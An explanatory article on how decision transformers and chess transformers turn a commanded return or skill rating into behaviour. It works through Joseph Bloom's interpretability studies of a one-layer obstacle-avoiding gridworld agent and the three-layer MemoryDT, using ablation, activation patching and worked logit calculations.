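# How decision transformers and chess transformers use a commanded return or skill level

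## Commanding a level of performance from a sequence model

A decision transformer is a neural network that chooses actions for an agent by continuing a record of the agent's past, much as a language model continues a text. The record includes a number before each observation, called the return-to-go, which is the sum of the rewards still to come in the episode. At run time nobody knows that sum yet, so the user enters the sum they want, and the network produces the sort of action that went with such a sum in its training data. A high number should produce skilled play, and a low number poor play. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the design as an alternative to the standard methods of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn to collect reward.

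Chess transformers are closely related to decision transformers. A transformer trained to predict the next move from records of human games must predict the moves of both beginners and masters. Some of these models receive the player's rating as an extra input, while others receive only the moves. In both decision transformers and chess transformers, a single set of weights covers many levels of skill, and a signal selects among them. Explaining how the network turns that signal into a different action, rather than just whether it does, requires examining its internal components.

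### Training and running the model

Training starts from a fixed collection of recorded episodes, which may come from experts, novices or agents that moved at random. For every step t of an episode of length T, the researchers add up the rewards from that step to the end:

R(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)

They can do this only afterwards, once the episode is over, and nobody has to judge whether the agent played well. Each episode then becomes a repeating sequence of return-to-go, observation and action:

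R(1), o(1), a(1), R(2), o(2), a(2), …

Each entry is one token, the unit a transformer processes. Separate learned linear layers turn returns, observations and actions into vectors, and the model adds to each a learned vector that marks the time step. In the version by Chen and colleagues, the transformer receives the last K steps, or 3K tokens, and a mask stops each position from using later ones. These networks are small by current standards. Those for simulated walking robots had three layers, one attention head per layer and K = 20, and those for Atari games had six layers, eight heads per layer and K = 30 or 50.

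The model predicts each action from the position of the observation just before it, where the return-to-go and the observation are available but the action is not. One position later, the input would already include that action. Training adjusts the weights to bring the prediction closer to the recorded action. Most reinforcement learning methods estimate how good a situation is, but this model never does.

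As an example, an agent starts in the lower left square of a 3 × 3 grid, and the goal is in the upper right. Each move earns −1 point, except the move onto the goal, which earns 10. The table shows a shortest route, and its last column gives the labels for the same route when the only reward is 1 point for reaching the goal.

| Step | Square | Action | Reward | Return-to-go | Return-to-go if only the goal pays |
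|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | lower left | right | −1 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | lower middle | right | −1 | 8 | 1 |
| 3 | lower right | up | −1 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | middle right | up | +10 | 10 | 1 |

An agent that wandered and took eight moves would earn 3 points in total, so its episode would start in the same lower left square, with 3 as its first token.

To run the trained model, a user chooses a target return, say 7, and puts it in as R(1). The model outputs an action, the environment returns a reward and a new observation, and the program updates the token by subtraction:

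R(t+1) = R(t) − r(t)

After the first move the token becomes 7 − (−1) = 8, as in the recorded episode. Suppose the agent makes two good moves and then bumps into a wall, so it loses a point and stays in the lower right square. The token rises to 10, but the agent is still two moves from the goal and can earn at most 9. No training episode paired that square with a token of 10. A single mistake can therefore push an ordinary target out of the training range mid-episode.

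When the only reward comes at the end, this drift cannot happen, because the update has no reward to subtract until the episode is over. A token set to 1 stays at 1 however badly the agent is doing. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, observe that a constant token works like a goal that is fixed for the whole episode. Many gridworld tasks give a reward only at the end, including some in which that reward shrinks with the time taken. In those tasks, a token of 0.9 amounts to "arrive quickly", and it stays at 0.9 even after the agent has taken too long to earn that reward.

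Wang and colleagues also point out that, when rewards are frequent, a list of past return tokens contains the latest return-to-go plus a list of the rewards already received, because R(t) − R(t+1) is just the reward r(t). Only the latest token concerns future rewards. In theory, the earlier ones are redundant wherever past rewards add nothing to what the observations and actions already reveal, and a version of the model that uses only the latest return-to-go scored about 10% higher on their locomotion tasks. A component inside the model that reads an old return token may therefore be picking up past reward rather than the user's command.

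A model can also gather fresh episodes and learn from them. Before training on a new episode, the program usually replaces the target with the return the agent achieved, a step that *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) describes as hindsight return relabelling. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) lists variants in which a second network predicts a suitable return-to-go, so a person doesn't have to choose one.

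### Why one model can play well or badly

The training objective contains no preference for good actions. It scores the model on matching whatever the recorded agent did, so a clumsy episode with a low label is as legitimate a lesson as an expert episode with a high one. With enough data, the ideal prediction for an action a, given observation o and return-to-go R, follows from Bayes' rule:

P(a | o, R) = P(a | o) × P(R | o, a) / P(R | o)

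The model takes how often the recorded agents chose an action in the current state and scales that by how often the action led to the commanded return.

Suppose 100 recorded episodes pass through a fork in a corridor, and an episode earns 1 point if the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent turned right in 40 episodes and reached the goal in 30 of them. It turned left in the other 60 and reached the goal in 6. A model that ignored the return would turn right 40% of the time. A model given a return-to-go of 1 should turn right 83% of the time, because 30 of the 36 successful episodes went right. Given a return-to-go of 0, it should turn right 16% of the time, because 10 of the 64 unsuccessful episodes did. The more likely action switches from left to right somewhere between 0 and 1, but the data do not determine where, because no episode had a return between those values.

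An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how much the return label contributes. In their Key-to-Door task, an agent must pick up a key in one room, pass through an empty second room and open a door in a third. It is rewarded only for opening the door. They trained on 10,000 episodes of random actions, which succeed 3.1% of the time. Plain imitation of those episodes succeeded 1.6% of the time, while the decision transformer succeeded 94.6% of the time. Imitating only the successful episodes worked 95.1% of the time, so the gain comes from sorting behaviour by its outcome and not from anything peculiar to transformers. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, cites a similar finding by Emmons and colleagues, whose much smaller network without attention matched the decision transformer on most locomotion tasks when it received the same return signal.

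It would be a mistake, though, to think of the model as a filter that discards the weak episodes. On the Atari game Breakout, where Chen and colleagues used only 1% of the available data, imitation of the best tenth scored 28.5 on a scale where a professional gamer scores 100. The decision transformer scored 267.5. Mediocre episodes evidently teach the model things about the game that it can use when the target is high. The model can sometimes also join pieces of different episodes. Trained on 1,000 random walks through a 20-node graph, it produced routes close to the shortest possible, and about 16% of its paths were new combinations that appeared nowhere in the data. (In that experiment the model generated its own return tokens, with a built-in bias towards short paths.)

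Under the formula, a high target return in a random environment selects actions with a good best case rather than a good average, a weakness Rawat notes. Suppose turning right earns 10 points one time in ten and otherwise nothing, while turning left always earns 5. Every recorded return of 10 followed a right turn, so a target of 10 leads the model to turn right, which earns an average of 1 point.

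Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, describe the ideal decision transformer as a family of policies, one for each target return. Real models vary widely in how closely they match this ideal. In the original experiments, achieved returns followed the target closely on several tasks, but Yang and Zhang found that several later variants barely responded to it on one of the locomotion benchmarks. The training objective doesn't force the network to use the return token if other inputs already predict the action well.

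### Signals that are given and signals that are inferred

One such input is the history, because an episode's earlier actions are strong evidence of who is acting. An agent that has blundered three times will probably blunder again. When Chen and colleagues cut the model's context to a single step, its score fell from 106.1 to 2.5 on the Atari game Pong and from 267.5 to 73.9 on Breakout. They suggest that the longer context lets the transformer identify which policy produced the actions. This is a hypothesis, since a longer context also supplies other information, such as the motion of objects across frames.

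A skill level can influence a model's decision as a given or an inferred signal. A given signal is an explicit input, such as a target return or a rating category. An inferred signal has no token of its own, so the network has to work it out from the play so far. Chess has clear examples of both, with players' strength measured on the Elo scale. Each player has an Elo rating, and the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. A lead of 400 points corresponds to an expected score of about 0.91 per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. After each game, a player's rating rises or falls in proportion to the gap between the actual and predicted results.

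In an experiment, a researcher can change a given signal while keeping the position and history fixed. An inferred signal is harder to isolate. To change it from outside, the researcher has to alter the earlier moves, which generally leads to a different position, where a different move may be best regardless of skill level. The alternative is to find where the network stores its estimate and change it there.

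A decision transformer receives both a return token and a history of play, and the two can conflict. In the training data, high return tokens mostly accompany competent histories. If a user sets a high target for an agent that has played badly so far, the model receives a combination that rarely appeared in training, and the training objective does not determine which signal should take priority.

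### Reading and changing the inside of a model

A transformer maintains a vector called the residual stream at every token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel. It begins as the token's embedding, and each component reads from it and adds its output back. Because components only add to the vector, an analyst can split its final value into the contributions of each one.

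Only attention heads move information from one position to another. The other main component, a small feed-forward network or MLP, works on each position separately. In a decision transformer, the return sits at one position and the model predicts the action at another. The return can therefore affect the action only if an attention head carries its influence across, as Joseph points out for a small gridworld agent in *Decision Transformer Interpretability*.

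A head's work divides into two parts. The QK part (for query and key) compares the current position i with itself and each earlier position j and produces weights A(i,j) that add up to 1. These weights set what the head reads. The OV part (for output and value) is a matrix that sets what the head writes when it reads a given vector x(j):

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i,j) · W_OV · x(j)

Elhage and colleagues stress that where an attention head reads is separable from what it writes, and a return token can act through either. A head may read the return and write a vector that grows with the number, making one action more likely. A change in the number may also alter the attention weights. Because these add up to 1, more attention to the return leaves less for the observation, which changes what the head writes about the observation. An attention map, which displays the weights A, can show where a head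 reads, but not what it writes or whether the decision depends on it.

Researchers usually measure the effect on a decision by the logit difference between two actions. Logits are the raw scores that the model assigns to actions before converting them to probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little, but the difference between two actions' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. At the fork above, the ideal difference between right and left is ln(30/6) = 1.61 for a return of 1 and ln(10/54) = −1.69 for a return of 0. A model that interpolated linearly between these values would change its preference at a return of 0.51, its switching threshold. A real network may not interpolate linearly, so its threshold may differ. Robots that output continuous forces have no logits for separate actions, so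 researchers measure the change in the force or in the return achieved.

Ablation removes a component's contribution to see which behaviour disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish zero ablation, which replaces the component's output with zeros, from mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over a dataset. They regard mean ablation as slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. Either method can understate a component's importance. In some language models, when researchers disable one attention head, other heads make up for around 70% of the lost effect.

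Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, saves an internal activation from one run and inserts it into the other. At the fork, one could save a head's output with the return at 1 and insert it into the run with the return at 0. If the logit difference then moved from −1.69 to 0.95, that head would account for 80% of the gap between the two runs. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, inserting an activation from the run that shows the behaviour into the one that doesn't tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. If a behaviour needs two components together, corrupting either one removes it, but restoring only one doesn't bring it back. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that an inserted activation may be incompatible with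 its new context, and recommends control patches at unrelated sites.

Return tokens seem well suited to patching because the two inputs need to differ only in a number. In longer contexts, however, changing one return token can also change the rewards that the sequence implies. If a researcher raises the latest token from 0 to 1 and leaves the previous one at 0, the sequence implies that the agent has just received a reward of −1, and any change in behaviour might be a response to that implied penalty. Yang and Zhang avoid this problem by shifting every return token in the context by the same amount, which preserves the implied rewards.

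When a signal has no token of its own, researchers can look for it with a linear probe. They collect activations from many games, label each with a property such as the player's rating, and fit a linear formula that predicts the label from the activation. If the probe succeeds on new games, the information is present in the activations, though the model may not use it.

Steering tests whether a model uses the skill information it encodes. One common method subtracts the average activation over games by weak players from the average over games by strong players. The researcher then adds the resulting skill vector to the residual stream, or subtracts it, while the model plays. Like ablation and patching, steering can show that a change inside the model causes a change in behaviour under the test conditions, but this does not show that the model ordinarily produces its behaviour the same way.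 The researcher must also choose the size of the vector carefully. Adding a large enough vector in almost any direction will take the activations outside their normal range and spoil the play, so making a model weaker is much less informative than making it stronger.

### Three questions about a commanded model

With these tools one can put the same three questions to an agent in a gridworld, a simulated robot and a chess model.

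- **Where does the signal enter the decision?** An answer names the components that read the return or the rating, or that assemble an estimate of skill from the history, and supports the claim with an intervention.
- **At what value does behaviour switch?** For separate actions this is the point at which the logit difference crosses zero, and it can vary from one situation to the next. A calibration curve, which plots achieved return against target return, gives a coarser view, because it averages over whole episodes and can look smooth even when single decisions flip abruptly.
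- **What happens outside the training range?** The architecture already constrains the answer. If the return embedding is a plain linear function of the number, doubling a large target roughly doubles the vector, and its effects may keep growing. Chen and colleagues normalise the embedding to a standard size, so that beyond some point a larger target produces almost the same vector as before. Whether the agent then keeps playing at its best or falls apart depends on what the later layers do with that vector, and only a test can settle it.

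## A one-layer agent that avoids obstacles

Joseph Bloom's *Decision Transformer Interpretability* (2023) analyzes a decision transformer with one layer and two attention heads. Paul Colognese suggested the project. The network is simple enough that a reader can trace the target return through much of it by hand and see what the analysis leaves unexplained.

### The task, the data and the model

The task is Dynamic Obstacles, from a collection of small grid environments called MiniGrid. An agent moves around a walled room among balls that shift at random on every step. It can turn left, turn right or go forward, and it has to reach a green goal square that always occupies the same corner. It sees a 7 × 7 patch of the room, with itself in the middle of the near edge. According to the Farama Foundation's *Dynamic Obstacles* page, an agent that reaches the goal after n steps earns

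1 − 0.9 × n / (maximum number of steps)

An agent earns 0 if it runs out of time and −1 if it hits an obstacle, which also ends the episode. According to Bloom, walking into a wall has the same penalty.

All the reward comes at the end, so the return token keeps its starting value for the whole episode. Bloom cut episodes off at 300 steps. If 300 is also the maximum in the formula, a return of 0.9 means reaching the goal after about 33 steps, and a return of 0.3 means reaching it after about 233. The slowest possible success earns 0.1, so an episode can return only −1, 0 or a value of at least 0.1.

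Bloom trained an agent on the task with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method, and saved the episodes it played while learning as training data, including early failures and later successes. He would have preferred to sample from agents of known and varied quality, but saving the training episodes was quicker. The resulting dataset had far more episodes with returns near 0.8 than near 0.3.

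He then trained decision transformers with zero, one or two layers, widths of 32, 64 or 128, two or four heads, and contexts of one, three or nine time steps. The model that performed well most reliably had one layer, a width of 128, two heads and a context of one time step. When it chooses an action, its only input tokens are the return and the current observation. It has no access to earlier actions that could indicate how well the agent has been playing, so the target return is its only direct signal of skill. It also receives the time step, as a learned vector added to both tokens.

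Bloom also removed some of the standard design's non-linear parts, including LayerNorm, a rescaling step that matters for extreme targets. Without them, he could write the model's preference between two actions as a sum of contributions from the observation token, each head and the MLP. He mostly tracked the logit difference between "forward" and "right". This ignores "left", but the left and right logits moved together closely enough for the comparison to be useful.

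### How well the agent hits its target

Bloom ran 500 episodes at each target return to draw the calibration curve. The curve was S-shaped, whereas a perfectly calibrated agent would produce a straight diagonal line. It is reliable at a target of −1, where the agent nearly always failed, at 0, where it usually survived until time ran out, and near 1, where it usually reached the goal.

Between −1 and 0, the curve is hard to interpret as success or failure because no episode can have a return in that range. An average return of −0.5 at a target of −0.5 would only mean that about half of the agents crashed and half survived. The shape of the curve there depends on how the network interpolates between two returns it was trained on.

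Low positive targets are different because an agent can earn 0.3 by arriving late. Given a target of 0.3, Bloom's agent earned closer to 0.8. His first explanation was that earning 0.3 requires arriving after a precise number of steps, which is difficult when randomly moving obstacles can delay the agent. A commenter objected that an agent aiming for 14 steps might take 10 one time and 18 another and still be calibrated on average. Bloom replied that this was probably right with unlimited data, but that the dataset contained few slow successes. He added that training probably penalizes the model much less for arriving at the wrong time than for crashing when it should succeed, so it may devote little of its capacity to timing.

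The commenter's argument is stronger. Obstacles would delay the agent and lower its return, but this agent's return was too high, which means it arrived too early. By the reward formula with a 300-step limit, it took about 67 steps when the target called for 233. The shortage of slow successes in the data is a better explanation, though nobody has tested it by retraining the model on a more even dataset.

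### Which behaviours depend on the target

For the rest of the analysis, Bloom compared three targets. He used 0.9 as the high target because the time penalty makes a return of 1 impossible.

| Behaviour | Target −1 | Target 0 | Target 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids walls | yes | yes | yes |
| Avoids obstacles | no | yes | yes |
| Avoids the goal | yes | yes | no |

The second and third rows match what the task requires. An agent told to earn −1 has to crash before it reaches the goal, and an agent told to earn 0 has to avoid both obstacles and the goal until time runs out. The first row is more surprising because the agent avoids walls even when its target is −1, although walking into a wall would earn −1, as walking into a ball would. Under the Bayes formula, a target of −1 should make "forward" more likely in front of a wall, but "forward" might still be unlikely if the recorded agent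 almost never walked into walls.

Only attention heads can carry the return to the observation's position, so every difference between the columns of this table must depend on head 0 or head 1. Bloom ablated each head and the MLP in turn to find out which components mattered for which behaviour. He used mean ablation, and zero ablation gave similar results. He illustrated the findings with three positions where the intact model gave "forward" a probability of about 0.

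| Component ablated | Square ahead | Target | Probability of "forward" after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | goal, approached from above | −1 | 0.48 |
| Head 1 | obstacle | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| MLP | goal, approached from the left | −1 | 0.88 |

Head 1 is thus necessary for avoiding the obstacle in the second position. Head 0 has a weaker effect. Ablating it made "forward" the most likely single action, but the agent would still turn slightly more than half the time (0.24 right and 0.28 left).

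Both heads work by discouraging actions. Head 0 discourages entering the goal at targets of −1 and 0 but does not encourage it at 0.9, and head 1 discourages hitting obstacles at targets of 0 and above but does not encourage it at −1. The push towards the goal and the avoidance of walls both come from the observation token, which generally favours "forward" when no wall is ahead. The MLP amplifies the heads' output.

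This division of labour was cleaner than one commenter had expected, and Bloom said it surprised him too. He saw no strong reason to expect it in larger models. The ablations show that the agent needs head 1 to avoid an obstacle at a target of 0.9, but not that head 1 is where the target has its effect. A more direct test would be to record head 1's output at a target of −1, insert it into a run at 0.9, and see whether the agent now walks into the ball. Bloom listed this technique, activation patching, as future work.

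The MLP receives information about the return only through the attention heads. So if ablating the MLP makes the agent enter the goal from the left when the target is −1, a head must have supplied the target, even though Bloom found that head 0 does not keep the agent from entering in that position. Perhaps both heads carry the information and either is enough.

The same goal square involves different components depending on the direction of approach, because the goal is in a corner and the network reads fixed positions in its field of view. An agent coming from above has the side wall on its left, while one coming from the left has a wall on its right, so the network receives different inputs. Bloom points out that the walls, the corner and the goal's constant colour give the model many ways to recognise the same situation, which makes it harder to work out which one it uses. He could not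 fully explain why the model tends to move clockwise around the room, but he suspected that the PPO agent had succeeded that way early on and then filled the dataset with clockwise routes.

### Why the agent avoids walls so strongly

MiniGrid describes each square with three numbers, for the type of object, its colour and the state of a door. A wall is object 2 and colour 5, for instance, and a ball, which serves as the obstacle, is object 6 and colour 2. These numbers are arbitrary labels, but Bloom fed them into the network as quantities. The goal is object 8, so the first linear layer received an object value for an obstacle that was three-quarters of the value for the goal. The usual remedy is one-hot encoding, which gives each type of object its own input, set to 1 if the object is present and 0 if not. Bloom left it out to keep the analysis simple.

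For the square directly ahead of the agent, the layer multiplies the object number by a weight that adds 0.27 per unit to the forward-minus-right logit difference, and the colour number by a weight that subtracts 0.742 per unit. The four kinds of square then make these contributions:

| Square ahead | Object | Colour | 0.27 × object − 0.742 × colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 1 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Wall | 2 | 5 | −3.17 |
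| Obstacle | 6 | 2 | 0.14 |
| Goal | 8 | 1 | 1.42 |

The wall stands out because grey happens to be colour 5. Its contribution of −3.17 does not depend on the return, so it applies at every target. This helps explain why the agent avoids walls even when it is supposed to crash. The goal attracts the agent mildly, and an obstacle has almost no effect.

Bloom attributes this pattern to the encoding, which clearly matters but did not force the result. With the colour weight fixed at −0.742, any object weight between about 0.09 and 0.25 would have made obstacles repel the agent and the goal attract it. Training settled just above that range, at 0.27. The effect of an obstacle in the observation token may be close to neutral because the right response depends on the target, which the token does not encode. The weights alone are not enough to distinguish this explanation from Bloom's.

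The encoding had a more visible effect on earlier versions of the model, which learned to avoid obstacles and then avoided the goal as well. An agent enters the goal only on the last step of a successful episode, so such moves are rare in the data. Bloom fixed the problem by showing the model the final steps of episodes more often during training. He later reported in a comment that he had repeated the study with a better encoding and found mostly similar results that were somewhat easier to interpret.

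The table covers only two of the model's inputs. The 49 visible squares have 98 object and colour numbers, and many of the others have weights large enough to affect the decision. (The door channel is always zero in this room, and training shrank its weights to around 10⁻³⁸.) The calculation shows one square's influence, which the rest of the view can outweigh.

### The obstacle circuit

Bloom's most detailed explanation concerns head 1 and the balls. It starts with the return embedding, a fixed vector u multiplied by the return R. The vector u has a component of 1.13 in the forward-minus-right direction, so the embedding at the return's position has a component of about 1.02 in that direction for a target of 0.9, and −1.13 for a target of −1. Between right and left, the embedding is close to neutral, at −0.16.

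Next, head 1 divides its attention between the return and the observation. Bloom found that the square ahead changes the score for attending to the return, with weights of −0.244 for the object number and −0.217 for the colour number. Anything other than an empty square lowers the score and moves attention to the observation.

When the head attends to the observation, its OV part changes the "forward" logit by −0.864 for each unit of the object number of the square ahead and by +0.168 for each unit of its colour number. Combining Bloom's weights with the codes for each kind of square gives the following values, where the last column assumes that the head attends only to the observation.

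| Square ahead | Change in the score for reading the return | Change in the "forward" logit |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | −0.24 | −0.86 |
| Wall | −1.57 | −0.89 |
| Obstacle | −1.90 | −4.85 |
| Goal | −2.17 | −6.74 |

An obstacle ahead thus draws head 1's attention to the observation, and the head's output then strongly suppresses "forward". The MLP amplifies this suppression, which helps it outweigh the observation token's own contribution in favor of "forward". When a wall is ahead, the head adds almost no suppression, and none is needed because the observation token already suppresses "forward".

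Bloom's account includes a third effect. Since the return embedding points towards "forward", he reasons that a head that stops reading the return also stops passing on that encouragement. This step does not follow from the figure of 1.13, because the head's OV matrix can shrink the vector, enlarge it or turn it in another direction before the head writes anything. With A as the attention weight on the return and w as the forward-minus-right direction, the return's direct contribution through the head is

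A × R × (w · W_OV u)

The figure of 1.13 is w · u, which leaves out the OV matrix. It equals w · W_OV u only if the matrix leaves that part of the vector unchanged. In principle, reading a high return through head 1 could even discourage "forward". The value of w · W_OV u for head 1 would settle this, but Bloom's write-up does not give it. Bloom did include the OV matrix when calculating the suppression that comes from reading the observation, so that result does not have this problem.

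The attention scores also suggest why the brake should engage at high targets and release at low ones, a point Bloom leaves implicit. A score is the product of a quantity computed from the observation and one computed from the return token. The return token contains R times a fixed vector, so that vector's contribution to the score is proportional to R. (The middle column of the table gives this contribution for R = 1.) An obstacle ahead reduces attention to the return when the target is positive. At a target of −1 the sign flips and the obstacle increases attention to the return, which leaves less for the observation and so suppresses "forward" less. At a target of 0 the contribution is zero, and the time vectors and the observation's own score determine how attention is split.

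The circuit explains how the agent stops in front of an object, but the last row of the table suggests that it doesn't fully explain how the agent distinguishes an object it should avoid from one it should walk onto. At a target of 0.9 the agent is supposed to enter the goal, but head 1 appears to suppress "forward" even more strongly in front of the goal than in front of a ball. If the head is attending mainly to the observation, the observation token's extra push towards the goal, 1.42 against 0.14, is too small to make up the difference. The agent must be using something else to distinguish the goal from a ball, perhaps the walls around the corner or the MLP's response to the whole pattern.

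Bloom describes this work as a proof of concept and practice, not as rigorous evidence. He found the circuit by playing the game and watching the model's activations, and he notes that an analysis limited to linear contributions could miss counterexamples. To make the model easier to interpret, he penalized large weights and kept training long after the error had stopped falling. He saw some evidence that the model performed well long before it became interpretable. A model trained only to perform well may be much less orderly. One layer, three actions and a single time step also avoid most of the complications of larger transformers, so he regards his success as only weak evidence that the approach will work on them. His next model, MemoryDT, had three layers.

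### How a number becomes a switch

A return token is just a number multiplied by a fixed vector, so raising the target a little changes the input a little. The agent's behaviour can nevertheless switch abruptly. The simplest way for this to happen needs only one head that reads the return with a constant attention weight A. Ignoring the MLP, the logit difference between "forward" and "right" is then a straight line:

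D(R) = c + mR, where m = A × (w · W_OV u)

Here c collects everything that does not depend on the return, such as the observation token's own push. The preferred action changes where D(R) = 0, so the switching threshold is

R* = −c / m

The numbers in this example are illustrative and do not come from Bloom's model. Suppose that c = −1, the head gives half its attention to the return, and each unit of return adds 4 to the logit difference after passing through the OV matrix. Then m = 2 and the threshold is 0.5. If these are the only two actions, the probability of "forward" at a target of 0.6 is 55%. Multiplying both c and m by 5 leaves the threshold at 0.5 but raises that probability to 73%. The ratio of c to m sets the threshold, while their size sets how sharply the probability changes around it. A different observation gives a different c and therefore a different threshold. If c were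 −1.6 and m were still 2, the agent would prefer "forward" only at targets above 0.8.

But this simple version cannot account for Bloom's agent, because raising the target in it would push the logit difference the same way in every position. Raising the target makes his agent less likely to go forward when a ball is ahead and more likely to when the goal is ahead. A commenter asked whether the agent with a target of −1 was roughly the agent with a target of 1 plus a constant bias to the left. Bloom answered that the two behave in characteristically different ways, and the target's opposite effects when a ball or the goal is ahead rule out a constant bias.

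What the model needs is for the effect of the return to depend on the square ahead, and an attention weight that responds to both can provide this. In a second illustrative example, an obstacle is ahead, and everything outside the head adds 2 to the logit difference. Reading the return adds R, and reading the observation subtracts 6. The weight on the return is

A = 1 / (1 + e^(4R))

which falls as the target rises, as the attention scores suggest it should. Then

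D(R) = 2 + A × R − 6 × (1 − A)

At a target return of −1, the head gives 98% of its attention to the return, and the logit difference is 0.9, so the agent goes forward into the ball. At 0, attention splits evenly between the return and the observation, and the difference is −1. At 0.9, nearly all the attention is on the observation, and the difference is −3.8. The agent stops choosing forward once the target rises above about −0.2. In this example, the return affects the action mainly by changing how much the head attends to the obstacle, and its direct effect is small.

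As with the fork in the corridor, the training data would not determine such a threshold, because no episode had a return between −1 and 0.

Bloom gives two accounts of the target return at which the agent starts avoiding obstacles. When discussing the ablation of head 1, he writes that the agent does not walk into obstacles at targets above 0.2 or 0.3. In his summary, he writes that head 1 prevents collisions at targets of 0 and above, which agrees with his table of behaviours. The higher threshold cannot hold everywhere, because his agents usually survived 300 steps at a target of 0, which they could not have done without avoiding balls. It may apply only to the position he was examining, since thresholds vary with the observation. Checking this would require scanning the target at many positions and recording where each logit difference crosses zero. Bloom included a tool for such scans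 in the app he released with the model.

The calibration curve can't replace such a scan, because small probabilities add up over an episode. Suppose an agent meets a ball 50 times in an episode and has a 2% chance of stepping forward each time. It would survive only 36% of episodes, even though it is far more likely to turn away at each ball. The curve can therefore fall sharply at a target well above the threshold for any single decision.

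A similar limitation applies to *Decision Transformer Pocket*, a smaller and more recent model. Its agent starts in a corridor near a reward of 0.4. To earn the larger reward of 1.0, it must move away from the nearby one, collect a key, pass through a door and claim a treasure. After training on 4,000 episodes of mixed quality, the 18,371-parameter model took the nearby reward in all 300 test episodes with a target of 0.4, and the treasure in all 300 with a target of 1.0. A control network that received the same observations and actions but no target took the nearby reward in 33.3% of the first set and the treasure in 66.7% of the second. The tests used three starting positions, so these figures would result if the control always took the nearby reward from one position and the treasure from the other two. The control had only 595 parameters, but a larger one would have had the same problem,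 since nothing in its input distinguishes the two commands.

The corridor model clearly uses its target, and its preference must change somewhere between targets of 0.4 and 1.0. But a threshold of 0.41 would produce the same test results as one of 0.99. The preference might also switch more than once, or at different values from different starting positions. If it switches only once from a given starting position, one could test the midpoint, 0.7, and then keep halving the interval that contains the change. Six tests would locate the threshold to within 0.01.

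## A three-layer agent that must remember an instruction

Joseph Bloom's one-layer agent chose each action from a target return and a single view of the room. His next model, MemoryDT, has three layers and plays a game it cannot solve from the current view alone. Bloom introduced it in *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator* (2023). He called that work "mostly model psychology" because he had studied the model's behaviour closely but had not yet worked out its circuits. In *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT*, Bloom and Bailey (2023) traced how the network represents the object it has to remember. The two posts explain the model's memory much better than its use of the target return.

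### One corridor and one decision

The task, like Dynamic Obstacles, comes from MiniGrid. According to the Farama Foundation's *Memory* page, the agent starts in a small room where it sees an object. It then goes along a narrow hallway to a split with an object at each end, and it has to go to the one that matches the first object. In Bloom's version, every object is a key or a ball, and the first object serves as the instruction. Episodes differ only in which object is the instruction and which end object is on the left, so there are four versions of the room.

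The quickest solution takes six actions: four steps forward, a turn, and a last step towards the matching object. It earns 0.892, the highest return available. The reward formula for Dynamic Obstacles gives exactly this number for six steps out of a limit of 50. The agent earns 0 if it goes to the wrong object, which ends the episode, or if it runs out of time. All the reward comes at the end, so the return token keeps its value throughout.

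On this route the agent sees the instruction only in its first view, directly to its left. By the time it reaches the split, the instruction is behind it. MemoryDT receives the last nine time steps as input, so the first view is still in its context, but an attention head has to move the information from that view to the current time step.

To produce training data, Bloom first trained a recurrent network on the task with PPO. He then recorded 24,000 episodes of its play, one third at temperature 1 and two thirds at temperature 5. Temperature controls how randomly an agent picks among its options. The program divides each logit by the temperature τ before converting it to a probability:

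P(a) ∝ e^(logit(a) / τ)

MiniGrid agents have seven actions, though only left, right and forward are useful here. Suppose the best action's logit is 5 points above each of the other six. At temperature 1 the agent picks that action 96% of the time, and at temperature 5 only 31%. Bloom used the high temperature to push the agent off the shortest route, so that the data would include mistakes and some recoveries.

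MemoryDT has eight attention heads in each of its three layers, a residual stream of 256 numbers and more than a million parameters. Its context holds 26 tokens, made up of nine sets of return, observation and action minus the final action, which the model has to predict. Unlike the one-layer agent, it includes LayerNorm, which rescales the vector at each position to a standard size. It also has the one-hot encoding of the room that Bloom left out of the earlier model.

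### Success and failure on command

Bloom studied MemoryDT through an app that let him move the agent with the keyboard and see the probability the model gave to each action. At a target of 0.9, the model consistently walks to the end of the corridor, turns towards the object that matches the instruction and steps forward, with high confidence at every step. At a target of 0, it takes the same route but turns the other way and walks to the wrong object. This is different from playing carelessly, because an agent can reach the wrong object reliably only if it uses the instruction as much as a successful agent does.

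The turn at the split is the only real decision. Once the agent has turned, the model moves it forward, even if the model gave the other direction a higher probability one step earlier. If a user sets the target to 0.9 and then forces a wrong turn, the agent generally continues to the wrong object. The recent history outweighs the return token here, probably because the recorded agents nearly always stepped forward after turning at the split.

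The agent departs from its usual routine when the instruction is a key, the key is on the left and the target is about 0.9. The model then hardly prefers one turn to the other. If the agent always takes the most likely action, it turns right twice and faces back down the corridor, with the instruction in view. A third right turn points it at the key, and it collects the reward. Bloom calls this the "look back". With a target of 0 in the same position, the model turns right, towards the ball, with a probability of 88%. It evidently has the information it needs to pick the wrong object, even though it shows little preference for the correct one when the target is 0.9. Bloom pointed out this apparent contradiction but did not resolve it.

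MemoryDT's calibration curve resembled the one-layer agent's. It separates success from failure, but Bloom found that it had not learned how the return falls as the agent takes longer.

### A poor result or a noisy player

With a target of 0, the model also spreads its probability over more actions, including useless ones such as "drop" and "done", which get no weight at 0.9. The spread is widest after a user has moved the agent off its routine. One explanation is that almost any action is compatible with a return of 0. Another, suggested by how Bloom collected the data, is that the noisier agent fails more often, so a return of 0 is evidence that the noisier agent is acting.

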